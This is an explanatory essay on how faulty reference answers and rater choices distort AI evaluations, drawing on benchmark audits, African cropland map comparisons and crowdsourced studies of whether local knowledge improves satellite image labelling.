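# Who should write the reference answers when AI is evaluated in unfamiliar places

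## What a reference answer is and when a developer cannot write it

To evaluate an AI system, a developer gives it a set of items (satellite images, exam questions, patients' histories, social media posts) and compares each output with a reference answer, which somebody has written in advance and which the evaluation treats as correct. The reference answers together make up the evaluation's answer key, and researchers often call them "ground truth". *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, defines that phrase more cautiously, as the labels that people assume to be correct when they train and evaluate models.

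Anyone can check whether a reference answer is correct when the question is a sum, but this is much harder when the question concerns a millet field in Mali, a national vaccine programme, or an insult in a language that nobody on the team speaks. Developers then depend on raters, the people who label items or grade outputs. A developer who does not know the answer will probably not notice when the reference answer is wrong.

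### How a key becomes a score

In the simplest case, a scoring program compares each output with its reference answer, and the score is the percentage that match. A match can mean identical text, a number within some tolerance, or a favorable verdict from an AI judge, which is a language model that grades another system's output. None of these methods checks whether the reference answer is correct. If it is wrong, a correct output is marked wrong, and the results don't distinguish it from a real mistake.

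Suppose a system is right on 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions, the answer key is wrong on 10% of them, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. The system earns a point when it and the key are both right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so it scores 86%. A perfect system would score 90%, while a system that matched the key exactly, mistakes included, would score 100%.

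Something similar happened with *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which took its reference answers from prize-winning papers in mathematical modelling contests. One problem asks how fast the head of a dragon dance may move if no handle along the dragon's body may exceed 2 metres per second. The winning paper gave 1.406 metres per second because the contestants had checked only whole seconds and missed a peak in handle speed at 14.48 seconds. Twelve models found the right value, 1.246, but scored 49.82% on the task, while the two models that matched the paper's error scored 100%. The mistake came to light because an answer can be checked against the speed limit without relying on the paper. If the head moved at 1.406 metres per second, one handle would reach 2.26.

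Wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading faults can all look like model errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the three, giving as an example of a grading fault a program that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent model errors from six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions and 95 to grading, which left 19 real errors. That ratio overstates how bad an average key is, because for four of the six benchmarks the reviewers saw only questions that one model had failed on every attempt, and bad keys are more common among those questions. Faults can still have a large effect on overall scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that correcting *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level academic questions, raised the accuracy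 of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty items.

Some wrong answer keys are easy to catch. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, checked by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered "correctly" and found two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam. This method works because the models are good at high-school statistics. On a question about local practice, however, the models may well have been trained on the same outside sources the developer used. Their answers would then match the wrong key, and the question would never be flagged for review.

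### Four kinds of target

Whether a key is wrong depends on what would make an answer right, and items differ in this.

Whether a plot is farmed, for example, is a physical fact. The answer is yes if somebody grew crops there in the period in question, whatever anyone thinks. The developer has to choose the period and define "farmed", including whether fallow land or pasture counts, but after that a visit to the plot will usually settle the question. Field visits, examinations of patients and laboratory results are firsthand evidence, but records and images are not.

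Whether a care plan is safe is a matter of professional judgement. A good answer is one that competent practitioners would defend, given the patient's condition and what the clinic can actually provide. Outcomes are a weak check, because a patient can do badly under a safe plan or well under a reckless one. When several answers are defensible, a single reference answer depends partly on whom the developer asked. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in a question about whether momentum in a tennis match is real. Ten of eleven prize-winning papers concluded that it is, but the original reference answer came from the one that concluded it is not. Scored against all eleven, a model gets 0.909 if it agrees with the majority and 0.091 if it agrees with the original reference. Wu and colleagues kept the task but left it out of any headline ranking.

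Some questions are settled by a local rule, such as which vaccine the government funds for a particular child. A developer can look up the answer in the text in force in that jurisdiction on that date, provided that they know the rule exists, find the current version and apply it properly. Developers can misapply a rule even when they have the text. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined 300 tax cases whose instructions say to enter zero if a certain subtraction gives zero or less. The program that produced the reference answers skipped this step. In one case it carried −1,090 dollars forward, so the reference answer was a refund of 387 dollars for a taxpayer who owed 703. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and raised the number of accepted answers from one model, Gemma 4 31B, from 195 to 220, though the model's answers hadn't changed.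 Xiao and Cai could find this error because the test included the instructions, whereas a developer who has never heard of a regional exception has no text to check the reference answer against.

The fourth kind of target is a community norm, as in "is this post offensive?" There is no fact beyond the judgement of the people concerned, so an answer can be right only relative to a named community. Often the best reference answer is a proportion, such as "70% of these readers find it offensive". Munir and colleagues report that raters inside a region often flag "exaggerated" depictions as harmful where outsiders may call them "representative". From findings like this they conclude that the idea of a single true label is a fallacy, and that disagreement between raters is a signal to preserve. That seems right for offensive posts, but it does not apply to the millet field, because if ten raters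 disagree about whether anyone planted it, some of them are mistaken.

Real evaluation items mix these kinds. For example, whether a care plan is safe in a rural clinic can depend on which drugs the clinic has in stock (a physical fact) and what a nurse may legally prescribe (a local rule).

### Contextual experts and generalists

A contextual expert has working knowledge of the place, rules or community that an item is about. A generalist is skilled or trained in the task but has no special knowledge of that place. The same person can be either, depending on the item. A nurse in Kigali is a contextual expert on what a Rwandan health centre can do for a feverish child, but a generalist on the vaccine schedule in Queensland. An image analyst in Vienna who labels plots in Zambia is a generalist, even if she has labelled thousands of them.

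The same is true within a single profession. Ansari and colleagues matched physics problems to reviewers from the same subfield, but left 14 of the 70 challenges in one benchmark unreviewed because they lacked people with the right expertise.

Credentials are an unreliable guide to who is a contextual expert. Munir and colleagues found that papers rarely define expertise carefully, and that projects tend to prefer formal certificates to relevant experience. In one of their examples, which concerns simplified texts for people with intellectual disabilities, academic and clinical experts often overestimate how much these readers understand. The readers, rather than the clinicians, are therefore the contextual experts on whether a text is clear enough.

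Generalists are still useful. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement between raters, James (2026) notes that pooled labels from non-experts can be highly reliable for general tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. James adds that legal texts often need specialists, but warns that a group of similar experts may agree closely because they share a bias.

### What changes between places

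An invented example shows when an outsider's knowledge applies to a new place and when it doesn't. A developer knows district A well. In satellite images of A, green rectangles are irrigated fields, brown ploughed strips are rain-fed fields, and scrub is unfarmed land. The developer uses these rules to write the answer key for 100 plots in each of four districts. The system under test is crude and labels green rectangles as farmed and everything else as unfarmed.

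| District | Green rectangles | Ploughed strips | Scrub | Plots really farmed | System's true accuracy | Score against the developer's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 70% | 70% |
| D | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100% | 90% |

District B differs from A by label shift, a change in how common each label is. Farmed plots look the same in both districts, with three green rectangles to each strip, but B has twice as many farmed plots. In symbols, P(label) changes and P(input | label) stays fixed.

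In district C, only the distribution of inputs, P(input), changes. Forty plots are farmed, as in A, and any given picture has the same correct label in both districts, so P(label | input) stays fixed. But most of the farmed plots in C are ploughed strips, which the system misses.

District D shows concept shift, a change in which label is correct for the same input. The pictures come in the same proportions as in A, but here the strips are firebreaks that herders plough through their pasture. P(label | input) has changed. (The number of farmed plots falls as well, as a consequence. These changes seldom come one at a time.)

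In B and C the developer's key is right, so the lower scores reflect real errors by the system. In D the system is right about all 100 plots but scores 90%, the same as in A, because the key is wrong about ten of them. Someone comparing the scores from A and D would conclude that nothing had changed. Concept shift is the case in which the developer needs somebody who knows the place. It also happens outside images. The vaccine a child is due can depend on the country, and a word that is a joke in one town can be an insult in another.

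### Agreement between raters

Teams that cannot verify labels directly usually compare raters' labels with each other. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters look at the same 100 plots and each calls 10 of them cropland, including 5 that both choose. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 plots that neither calls cropland, so raw agreement is 90%.

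That figure flatters them. Both raters say "not cropland" nine times out of ten, so they would agree most of the time even if they labelled at random. Two such raters would both say "cropland" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of plots and both say "not cropland" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes chance agreement 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

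κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree systematically. The 0.44 fits the raters' low agreement on the plots that matter, the 15 that at least one rater called cropland. They agreed on only 5 of those.

James describes how kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare, and points to an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. Under AC1, chance agreement on these same plots is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and the score is about 0.88. So the same labels can look middling or excellent depending on the statistic. Researchers describe ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

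A high value of either statistic would not make the labels correct. Suppose that 20 of 100 plots are farmed, but the satellite photographed half of those after the harvest. Two careful raters each find the 10 plots with standing crops and miss the 10 bare ones. Raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, yet the answer key omits half the farmed plots. A system that correctly labels all 100 plots scores 90% against it. James treats this as the difference between reliability (raters apply a scheme consistently) and validity (the scheme captures what it should). Weighting raters by how often they agree with the others would not correct the key, since both raters made the same mistakes.

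Software can fail the same way. Xiao and Cai reran the code behind a set of bankruptcy questions and reproduced the published values, including those that conflicted with other parts of the benchmark. In a tax case from another benchmark, the law allows 2,000 dollars for the taxpayer and 2,000 for her dependent father. The reference program counted the father twice and omitted the taxpayer, but its answer passed the check because the total was still 4,000 dollars. A second opinion is most useful when it rests on different evidence, as the speed limit did in the dragon dance example.

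### What papers say about their annotators

If agreement can't show that an answer key is correct, readers will at least want to know who wrote it. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, surveyed how often papers on natural language processing (NLP) report this. They used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the field's main conferences and in one of its journals. On a hand-coded sample of 41 papers, the model matched the agreed human coding 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other.

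The papers report how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of tasks and the annotators' level of expertise for 86.5%, but language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. For tasks from 2022 to 2025, they report the annotators' country of residence in 14.7% of cases and country of origin in 2.9%.

The survey also counts expertise as reported when a task needs no special knowledge, which covers 1,061 tasks, or 40% of the total. Papers state an actual level, such as specialist or student in a related field, for only 1,245 tasks, about 47%. The label "needs no special knowledge" is also open to dispute, since a worked example in the instructions to the extracting model applies it to hate-speech labelling, where knowledge of the community can decide the answer.

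Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that their rates may be optimistic, because their keyword search favoured papers that mention human annotation prominently. They also point out that a missing detail does not prove bad practice, since annotators may be well chosen even if the paper never mentions where they live. Papers that use annotators to evaluate a model's outputs leave out more of these details than papers that build a dataset.

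## Cropland in eight African countries, labelled from satellite images

Satellites can measure how green land is, but greenness alone doesn't show whether the plants are crops. Agencies that monitor harvests from space therefore start with a cropland map and look only at the pixels it marks as farmed. If the map marks forest as cropland, they may track the health of the forest instead. The choice of map can change how healthy a whole country's vegetation appears. GlobCover, a European map from 2009, makes vegetation in Malawi, Tanzania, Rwanda and Zambia look substantially healthier than other maps do.

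Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, where they tested 11 public maps in eight countries. Raters wrote the reference answers from satellite images.

### How the raters labelled the points

The team drew points at random within each country's borders. In Mali, where farmland is scarce, they divided the land into four bands by greenness and drew the same number of points from each, hoping to include more fields. Even so, only 10 of the 447 points fell on farmland.

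For each point, raters looked through images from every month of the country's growing season. The main images had pixels 3 metres wide, and raters could also consult sharper images in Google Earth Pro. They marked a point as cropland if they could see sowing, growing or harvesting in a field within a 12-month period. They could not see how any of the 11 maps had classified the point. At least two raters labelled every point (three in Rwanda and four in Togo), and the team discarded every point on which the raters disagreed, which left 3,386 points.

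Kerner and colleagues describe the raters only as "trained individuals". They don't report where the raters lived or whether any knew the regions, an omission that Kunilovskaya and colleagues found to be common, so it is safest to treat the raters as generalists. The instructions did include some local knowledge, since somebody had to decide which months make up the growing season in each country. Otherwise the answer key is based only on images.

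Field data can be obtained in at least five of the eight countries. The University of Maryland's *Helmets Field Training Team* page describes a separate project that collected crop labels with equipment called "Helmets" in Kenya, Mali, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

In Mali, 437 of the 447 reference points were labelled non-crop. The map published by Esri, a mapping software company, classified all 447 as non-crop. It therefore found none of the cropland, but its accuracy in Mali was about 97%, the highest of any map.

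The problem shows in two other measures: precision, the share of the points a map calls cropland that really are cropland, and recall, the share of the real cropland that the map finds. In Tanzania, the Esri map has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.17, so it is almost always right when it marks cropland but misses about five-sixths of the real cropland. In Uganda, Digital Earth Africa, a map made for the continent, finds most of the cropland (recall 0.84), but most of what it marks as cropland is something else (precision 0.29).

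F1 combines the two in a single number, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In terms of counts, this equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of farmed points the map identifies, FP the number of unfarmed points it labels as cropland, and FN the number of farmed points it misses. The formula leaves out correctly labelled unfarmed points, so correctly labelled desert doesn't add to a map's F1. Esri's F1 is 0.29 in Tanzania and zero in Mali.

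The table gives averages over the 11 maps and a twelfth that combines them by majority vote.

| Country | Reference points | Farmed points | Raters per point | Mean accuracy | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 573 | 36 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Malawi | 154 | 31 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Mali | 447 | 10 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Rwanda | 107 | 43 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Tanzania | 1,201 | 431 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
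| Togo | 182 | 51 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Uganda | 233 | 26 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Zambia | 489 | 20 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

By accuracy, Rwanda is the worst-mapped of the eight countries. By F1 it is the best.

F1 scores are hard to compare between countries because they depend on how common farmland is. Suppose a map finds 80% of farmed points in every country and wrongly marks 5% of unfarmed ones. If 400 of 1,000 points are farmed, roughly as in Rwanda, it has 320 hits, 80 misses and 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.85. If only 20 of 1,000 are farmed, roughly as in Mali, it has 16 hits, 4 misses and 49 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.38, even though the map is no worse at telling fields from other land. This difference in how common farmland is, called label shift, probably accounts for a good part of the gap between 0.71 and 0.21, but not all of it, since mean recall is also lower in Mali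 (0.44 against 0.72). Mali's figures are also very uncertain because they are based on only ten farmed points.

The maps also disagree with each other. In every country, all 11 agree that a pixel is cropland in less than 0.5% of cases, though this figure exaggerates the disagreement because several maps miss most fields and any one of them is enough to prevent unanimity. The results for Rwanda are better evidence of a problem, since the maps split five against six on 24% of its pixels.

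A majority vote of all 11 maps had a mean F1 of 0.65, the same as the best single maps, WorldCover from the European Space Agency and GLAD from the University of Maryland. Kerner and colleagues explain that voting helps only when the maps' errors are independent, and several of these maps share data or methods. They also found that maps built from separate regional models tended to beat maps built from one global model, although WorldCover is global and did well.

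### What counts as cropland

Every departure from the answer key counts as an error in these scores, but the maps don't all define cropland as the raters did. The raters counted only active fields, whereas several maps also include fallow land.

| Source of the definition | Fallow fields | Orchards and other tree crops |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answers | No | Not stated |
| WorldCover | No | No |
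| Esri | Yes | No |
| GFSAD | Yes | Yes |
| GLAD | Not stated | No |
| ASAP | Not stated | Yes |

GFSAD, a global map made to support food security analysis, explicitly counts coffee, tea and rubber as cropland. WorldCover classes such crops as trees or shrubs. ESA CCI Africa, another of the 11, has no explicit definition of cropland.

So if GFSAD marks a fallow field as cropland, the label fits GFSAD's own definition but counts as an error against the reference answers. GFSAD also represents 2015, while most of the reference answers describe 2019, and a farmer may have abandoned or cleared a field in between. Kerner and colleagues don't separate these mismatches from real mistakes, and they leave it to future work to identify which kinds of land the maps confuse with cropland.

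Definitions don't explain all the differences between datasets. *Landscape Dynamics (landDX) an open-access spatial-temporal database for the Kenya-Tanzania borderlands* includes 455 square kilometres of farmland that GFSAD lacks because it missed many small areas of subsistence farming. There were also errors in the other direction, with GFSAD showing 468 square kilometres of farmland that the regional database did not, much of it on the edges of large farming areas.

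### What the unanimity rule does to the scores

The rule that removed disputed points made the reference answers more trustworthy, but it probably also made the test easier.

Suppose that 80 of 100 plots are easy to read from an image and 20 are hard. A map gets 76 of the easy plots and 10 of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is 86%. The raters disagree about 12 of the hard plots, and the developer drops those plots. If the map gets 4 of the remaining 8 hard plots right, it scores 80 out of 88, or about 91%. The map still gets half of the hard plots right, but its score rises because hard plots now make up a smaller share of the test.

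The rule can also hide differences between maps. A better map might get the same 76 easy plots right and 15 of the 20 hard ones, for an accuracy of 91%. If it is right about 6 of the 8 hard plots that the rule keeps, it scores 93%, and the gap between the two maps shrinks from 5 points to about 2.

Discarding disputed points matters most if they are the ones people care about. Kerner and colleagues found that the maps disagree mostly along the edges between farmed and unfarmed land, where they note that cropland is likely to be expanding. If raters also disagree there, the rule leaves fewer points in those areas. After filtering, the random sample no longer represents each country's land, only the land on which raters agree. The paper does not give the number of points discarded, so readers cannot work out the size of the effect from it.

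There is still a good case for the rule, because a developer has no sound way to decide a disputed point without a field visit, and a wrong reference answer lowers the scores of maps that got the point right. In Mali, one unfarmed point mislabelled as farmed would make up about a tenth of the farmed class.

A rough calculation shows what unanimity buys. Suppose a hard plot really is farmed, and each rater independently has a 70% chance of seeing this. With one rater, 30% of the labels on such plots are wrong. Two raters agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the wrong one 9% of the time, so 58% of these plots survive and about 16% of the surviving labels are wrong. With four raters, only 25% survive, but just 3% of those labels are wrong. Extra raters give a cleaner key with fewer hard plots in it. (One consequence is that Togo's points, with four raters each, had to pass a stricter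 filter than Kenya's, with two.)

The calculation fails if the raters make the same mistakes. Kerner and colleagues argue that other raters with the same training would probably have produced similar results, but those results would also include any mistakes caused by the training.

Developers could get most of the benefit with less work by reporting how many items they dropped. In the example above, the map is right about 80 of the 88 remaining plots, or 91%. Depending on the other 12, its accuracy on all 100 is between 80% and 92%. A reader who sees that range won't mistake 91% for the map's accuracy across the whole district.

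### The same labels in a test of AlphaEarth

Researchers often reuse an answer key from an earlier study. AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google DeepMind, condenses a year of satellite and other data about each 10-metre square of land into 64 numbers. Given some labelled examples, a simple classifier can use those numbers to make a map. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (*AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025) assembled 15 tests from existing datasets to measure how well this works. One of the tests uses the African cropland labels.

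They thinned out the points so that no two were closer than 1.28 kilometres. They used 200 farmed and 200 unfarmed points to train the classifier and kept 2,156 for testing, of which 118 were farmed. They scored the result by balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of farmed and unfarmed points that a system gets right. A map that marks no cropland would get 50%, so this measure deals with the problem seen with Esri's map in Mali. AlphaEarth beat every other method in the comparison, and its reduction in errors was among the largest in the 15 tests.

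Brown and colleagues describe the unanimity rule as a way to ensure high-confidence labels. They also call the dataset a good proxy for farmland "in landscapes where there has been notable disagreement among existing mapping efforts". But the rule removed the points that the raters disagreed on, so the test is probably easier than this second description suggests, even if existing maps do disagree about the landscapes.

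The test also pools all eight countries. In the original dataset, well over half of the farmed points are in Tanzania and only ten are in Mali, so a system could fail completely in Mali without much effect on its score. With 118 farmed points in the test, each wrong label among them can change balanced accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points.

The result can't be compared with the scores of the 11 older maps, either. Kerner and colleagues had asked anyone making such a comparison to use the labels only for final testing, but AlphaEarth's classifier trained on 400 of them. That is a legitimate way to test how much a model can do with few labels, but the older maps were made without any of these labels.

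### Two interpreters against the official US map

Developers can settle disputed points instead of dropping them. Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* while checking the Cropland Data Layer, the US Department of Agriculture's annual crop map, which researchers often use as an answer key. They drew 385 random points from a single block of southern Maine, about 11 by 9 kilometres. Mughees and Montefoschi, who work at the Politecnico di Milano in Italy, each labelled every point as cultivated or not from aerial and satellite images, working independently and without seeing the official labels.

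The interpreters agreed on 351 points, or 91.2%, with a kappa of 0.63. On 27 of those, their shared answer differed from the official layer. The other 34 points were mostly ambiguous cases near the edge of cultivated land, such as fallow fields, pasture and recently disturbed ground. For 28 of these, they used the answer of the interpreter who had recorded more confidence at the time. For the remaining 6, where their confidence was equal, they looked again together, using images from several years and street-level photographs where available.

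The disputed points were kept, so the effect of dropping them can be calculated. The official layer matches the final answers on 91.7% of all 385 points, and on 324 (92.3%) of the 351 undisputed ones. Dropping the disputed points would have raised its score by only 0.6 percentage points, far less than in the invented example. The effect is small because only 34 points (9%) were disputed, and the layer matched the final answer on about 29 of them. Raters might well dispute many more points in a landscape of small mixed plots.

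Mughees and colleagues describe the 27 contradicted points as errors in the official layer, confirmed by two independent readings. Many of them probably are errors, since the layer is itself a classifier's output, its 30-metre squares often straddle the edge of a field, and earlier research had already found noisy pixels in it. But the classifier was trained on farmers' reports about their own fields, while the two interpreters had only images, so the interpreters may be wrong about some of the points. The team counted hay as cultivated and pasture as uncultivated, and the two can look much alike from above. Farmers in parts of Maine also grow blueberries on open barrens, which an outsider might mistake for scrub.

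The interpreters accepted only 69% of the points that the layer marks as cultivated. The layer may mark too much land as cultivated, or the interpreters may have failed to recognise some of the crops. A visit or a call to the farmer would have settled each of the 27 cases. The team acknowledges the lack of field observation as a limitation.

They also tested a classifier that took AlphaEarth's numbers as input and was trained on the official layer's labels. It agreed with the interpreters on 95.3% of points, more often than the layer did. The classifier alone matched the interpreters on 22 points and the layer alone on 8, a difference that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on if their errors are scattered, because scattered errors follow no pattern for it to learn. It would learn a consistent error, such as labelling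 every pasture as hay. The released version of AlphaEarth was also trained on the official layer, according to Brown and colleagues, so it may have already absorbed some consistent errors. If the interpreters are right, an evaluation that used the official layer as its answer key would mark the classifier's correct answers on those 22 points as wrong.

### Field boundaries drawn from Ghana and Kenya

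Marking where a field ends is harder than deciding whether it is farmed, and lenders, seed suppliers and crop forecasters all have uses for that information. *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa* (Estes, Wussah and colleagues, 2024) provides outlines of fields at 33,746 sites across the continent, drawn on satellite images from 2017 to 2023. The labelling teams came from two companies, Farmerline in Kumasi, Ghana, and Spatial Collective in Nairobi, Kenya, and many of their members are named as authors. This record of who did the work is much fuller than the one for the cropland points.

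The labellers had to pass a test on ten sites before they started. After that, the labelling platform slipped in sites that five experienced analysts had already outlined, at first one task in ten and later one in fifty, without telling the labellers which ones they were. It then compared the two sets of outlines by this formula:

quality = 0.55 × area + 0.225 × number of fields + 0.1 × edges + 0.125 × category

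"Area" measures how far the labeller and the expert agree on which land is field. "Number of fields" compares their counts, "edges" measures how closely their boundaries match, and "category" compares the class each assigned to a field. The average scores were 0.75 for area, 0.33 for number of fields and 0.05 for edges. The overall score was 0.61.

With those weights, the three published components add up to 0.49, so the category score must have averaged around 0.95 to bring the total to 0.61. The edge score is just 0.05, but it lowers the total very little because it carries a tenth of the weight. Someone could use these labels with some confidence to estimate how much land is farmed, but anyone who needs the boundary between two neighbours' fields should judge them by the edge score instead of the overall score.

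Scores on the hidden test sites measure how closely a labeller agrees with the experts, rather than how accurately either describes the ground, so low scores don't necessarily mean that the labellers were careless or the experts right. Both worked from images with a resolution of nearly 5 metres, too coarse to separate small fields packed closely together, and Estes and colleagues say that several reasonable readings are often possible. The experts also often disagreed with each other. When two supervisors graded the same 190 pieces of work, they gave the same grade on a five-level scale 46.8% of the time and agreed on pass or fail 74% of the time.

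The sample also excludes any farming area that the GLAD map misses altogether. To avoid wasting effort on empty land, the team chose sites where GLAD already showed at least half of the land as cropland. GLAD misses some cropland, and its mean recall in the eight-country test was 0.68.

Estes and colleagues kept disputed sites and published a measure of doubt for places that at least three people had labelled. It runs from 0, when the labellers agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly split, and gives more weight to labellers with better records. The average was 0.145, and high values were most common in a belt just south of the Sahara, from Ethiopia to the Atlantic coast. That belt includes southern Mali, so a unanimity rule might remove the most points in the country where the cropland maps did worst.

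The labellers in Ghana and Kenya outlined fields in dozens of countries. They know more about African farming than most people do, but a labeller from Kumasi may be no more familiar with the Ethiopian highlands than an analyst in Milan is. The published averages don't show whether the Ghanaian team did better in Ghana or the Kenyan team in Kenya. Other researchers have tested directly whether people label better near where they live.

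## Whether people label satellite images better near home

The largest test of this question came from Cropland Capture, an online game that ran from November 2013 to May 2014. Each player saw an image with a red box on it and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the box contained any cropland. About half the images came from satellites, and the rest were photographs taken on the ground. Salk, Sturn and colleagues (2016) analysed the results in *Local Knowledge and Professional Background Have a Minimal Impact* and found that players did only slightly better on images from places closer to home.

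The game had no answer key, so a player gained a point for agreeing with the other players and lost one for contradicting at least 80% of them. When opinion was more evenly split, "yes" and "no" both earned a point. Answering "maybe" never changed the score. Salk and colleagues measured accuracy similarly, as the share of a player's definite answers that matched the majority's.

### Home and away

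They compared each player's accuracy at home and elsewhere, using only players who had rated at least 1,000 images.

| Comparison | Players | Accuracy at home | Accuracy elsewhere | Players who did better at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country, at least 10 images there | 253 | 92.12% | 91.41% | 146 |
| Home country, at least 50 images there | 145 | 92.51% | 92.05% | 77 |
| Home continent | 337 | 91.35% | 91.30% | 175 |

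In the first row, the home advantage is 0.71 percentage points. If home made no difference, a split as uneven as 146 out of 253 would occur about 2% of the time, so the advantage may well be real. But with a threshold of only 10 images, a single mistake can move a player's home score by 10 points. With at least 50 home images per player, the advantage falls to 0.46 points, and the split is about what chance would produce.

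Salk and colleagues also measured the distance from each player's home city to each image, using about 2.07 million ratings from 301 players. In their simplest model, a player who is right 92% of the time at home is right 90.7% of the time at a distance of 10,000 kilometres. That model ignores differences in skill between players, so if those who live far from most of the images happen to be less careful, it counts their mistakes as an effect of distance. When Salk and colleagues allowed for these differences, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points over the same distance.

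### Marking players against the crowd

The main weakness of these comparisons is that they measure accuracy as agreement with the majority. Suppose the majority is wrong about 5 of every 100 images from a player's country, and local knowledge lets the player get 2 of those 5 right. Those 2 answers raise the player's real accuracy by 2 points but lower the measured accuracy by 2, because they contradict the majority. The measured home advantage was less than a point, so a larger real advantage could easily have gone undetected.

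In a companion paper, *Limitations of majority agreement in crowdsourced image interpretation*, Salk, Sturn and colleagues (2016) had two remote sensing specialists classify 343 images, including many that looked difficult. The majority of players disagreed with the specialists on 22% of the images. The crowd's error rate across the whole game was probably much lower, since these images were harder than average.

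Salk and colleagues defend scoring players by their agreement with the crowd because the crowd is usually right and agreement with it tracks other measures of a player's performance. That is a fair defence if the aim is to tell careful players from careless ones, but it is less convincing for local knowledge, which should help most on the images that most players get wrong.

An earlier study, *The Impact of Contributor Confidence, Expertise and Distance* (Comber, See and Fritz, 2014), compared volunteers' labels at 297 locations with labels that a panel of experts had agreed on, rather than with the majority's. The odds of a correct label fell by 2% for every 1,000 kilometres between the volunteer and the site. At that rate, a volunteer who is right 70% of the time near home would be right about 68% of the time at 5,000 kilometres. So distance has a small effect even with a different answer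 key, although these experts had also worked from images and may have shared some of the volunteers' mistakes.

### Green fields in Britain and Ireland

Salk and colleagues also ran one test in which the reference answers did not depend on the majority's votes. In Ireland and western Britain, stone walls and hedges divide bright green pasture into neat patches that look like crops from above. The team picked 84 images from this region that many players had marked as cropland, then used Google Earth and Street View (Google's photographs taken from the road) to confirm that the land contained no crops. The reference answer was "no" for all 84, so a local player who recognised pasture would count as right even if everybody else disagreed.

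Hardly anyone recognised it. Players from Britain and Ireland said "cropland" in 122 of their 127 definite answers (96.1%), and players from other countries did so in 2,866 of 2,952 (97.1%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

There were few ratings by locals, but enough to make a large advantage for them unlikely. If the ratings were independent, 5 right answers out of 127 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%. The choice of images should also have favoured locals slightly, because images entered the test when players got them wrong, and those players were mostly from elsewhere.

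The scoring may have influenced the answers, though. On images like these, a player who said "no" lost a point for contradicting the crowd, and the companion paper suggests that players picked up habits from this feedback. Against that, a British player who suspected pasture could have answered "maybe" at no cost, and only 1 of the 128 British and Irish ratings was a "maybe". (Players rarely used that option, even for images with no visible land.)

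The reference answers themselves are also open to some doubt. According to the companion paper, the game counted land regularly mown for hay as cropland, but not land used for grazing. A photograph from the road can show that a field is grass but not whether the farmer mows it every summer, which someone who farms nearby would probably know.

Even so, this is the best evidence that living in a country doesn't by itself help people read satellite images of it. Locals and outsiders also made the same mistake, so a developer can't rely on a statistical model that only compares raters with each other.

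### Twelve students and their confidence

People did feel surer about familiar places. In a separate exercise, 12 doctoral students at an international summer school listed places where they had lived and knew the landscape. They then identified the land cover in 624 images of familiar and unfamiliar places, recording their confidence each time, for a total of 1,516 ratings. On a scale from 0 for "sure" to 30 for "unsure", they averaged 6.24 in familiar places and 8.89 in unfamiliar ones. Salk and colleagues shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times and never got a gap that large.

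They suggest that confidence has little to do with performance, because the students' confidence varied much more with familiarity than accuracy had in Cropland Capture. But this compares the students' confidence with other people's accuracy in an easier task. They don't report how often the students were right, so the students may have had good reason to feel more confident about places near home. Comber, See and Fritz found that confident volunteers had about twice the odds of choosing the correct label.

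### Training in remote sensing

Cropland Capture players who worked in remote sensing or land cover agreed with the majority about as often as other players. Their accuracy stayed flat with distance from home, whereas other players' accuracy was slightly higher near home and fell with distance. These differences are also tiny. The model estimates accuracy right next to home at 95.6% for non-specialists and 95.0% for specialists, and the two groups are equal at about 9,200 kilometres.

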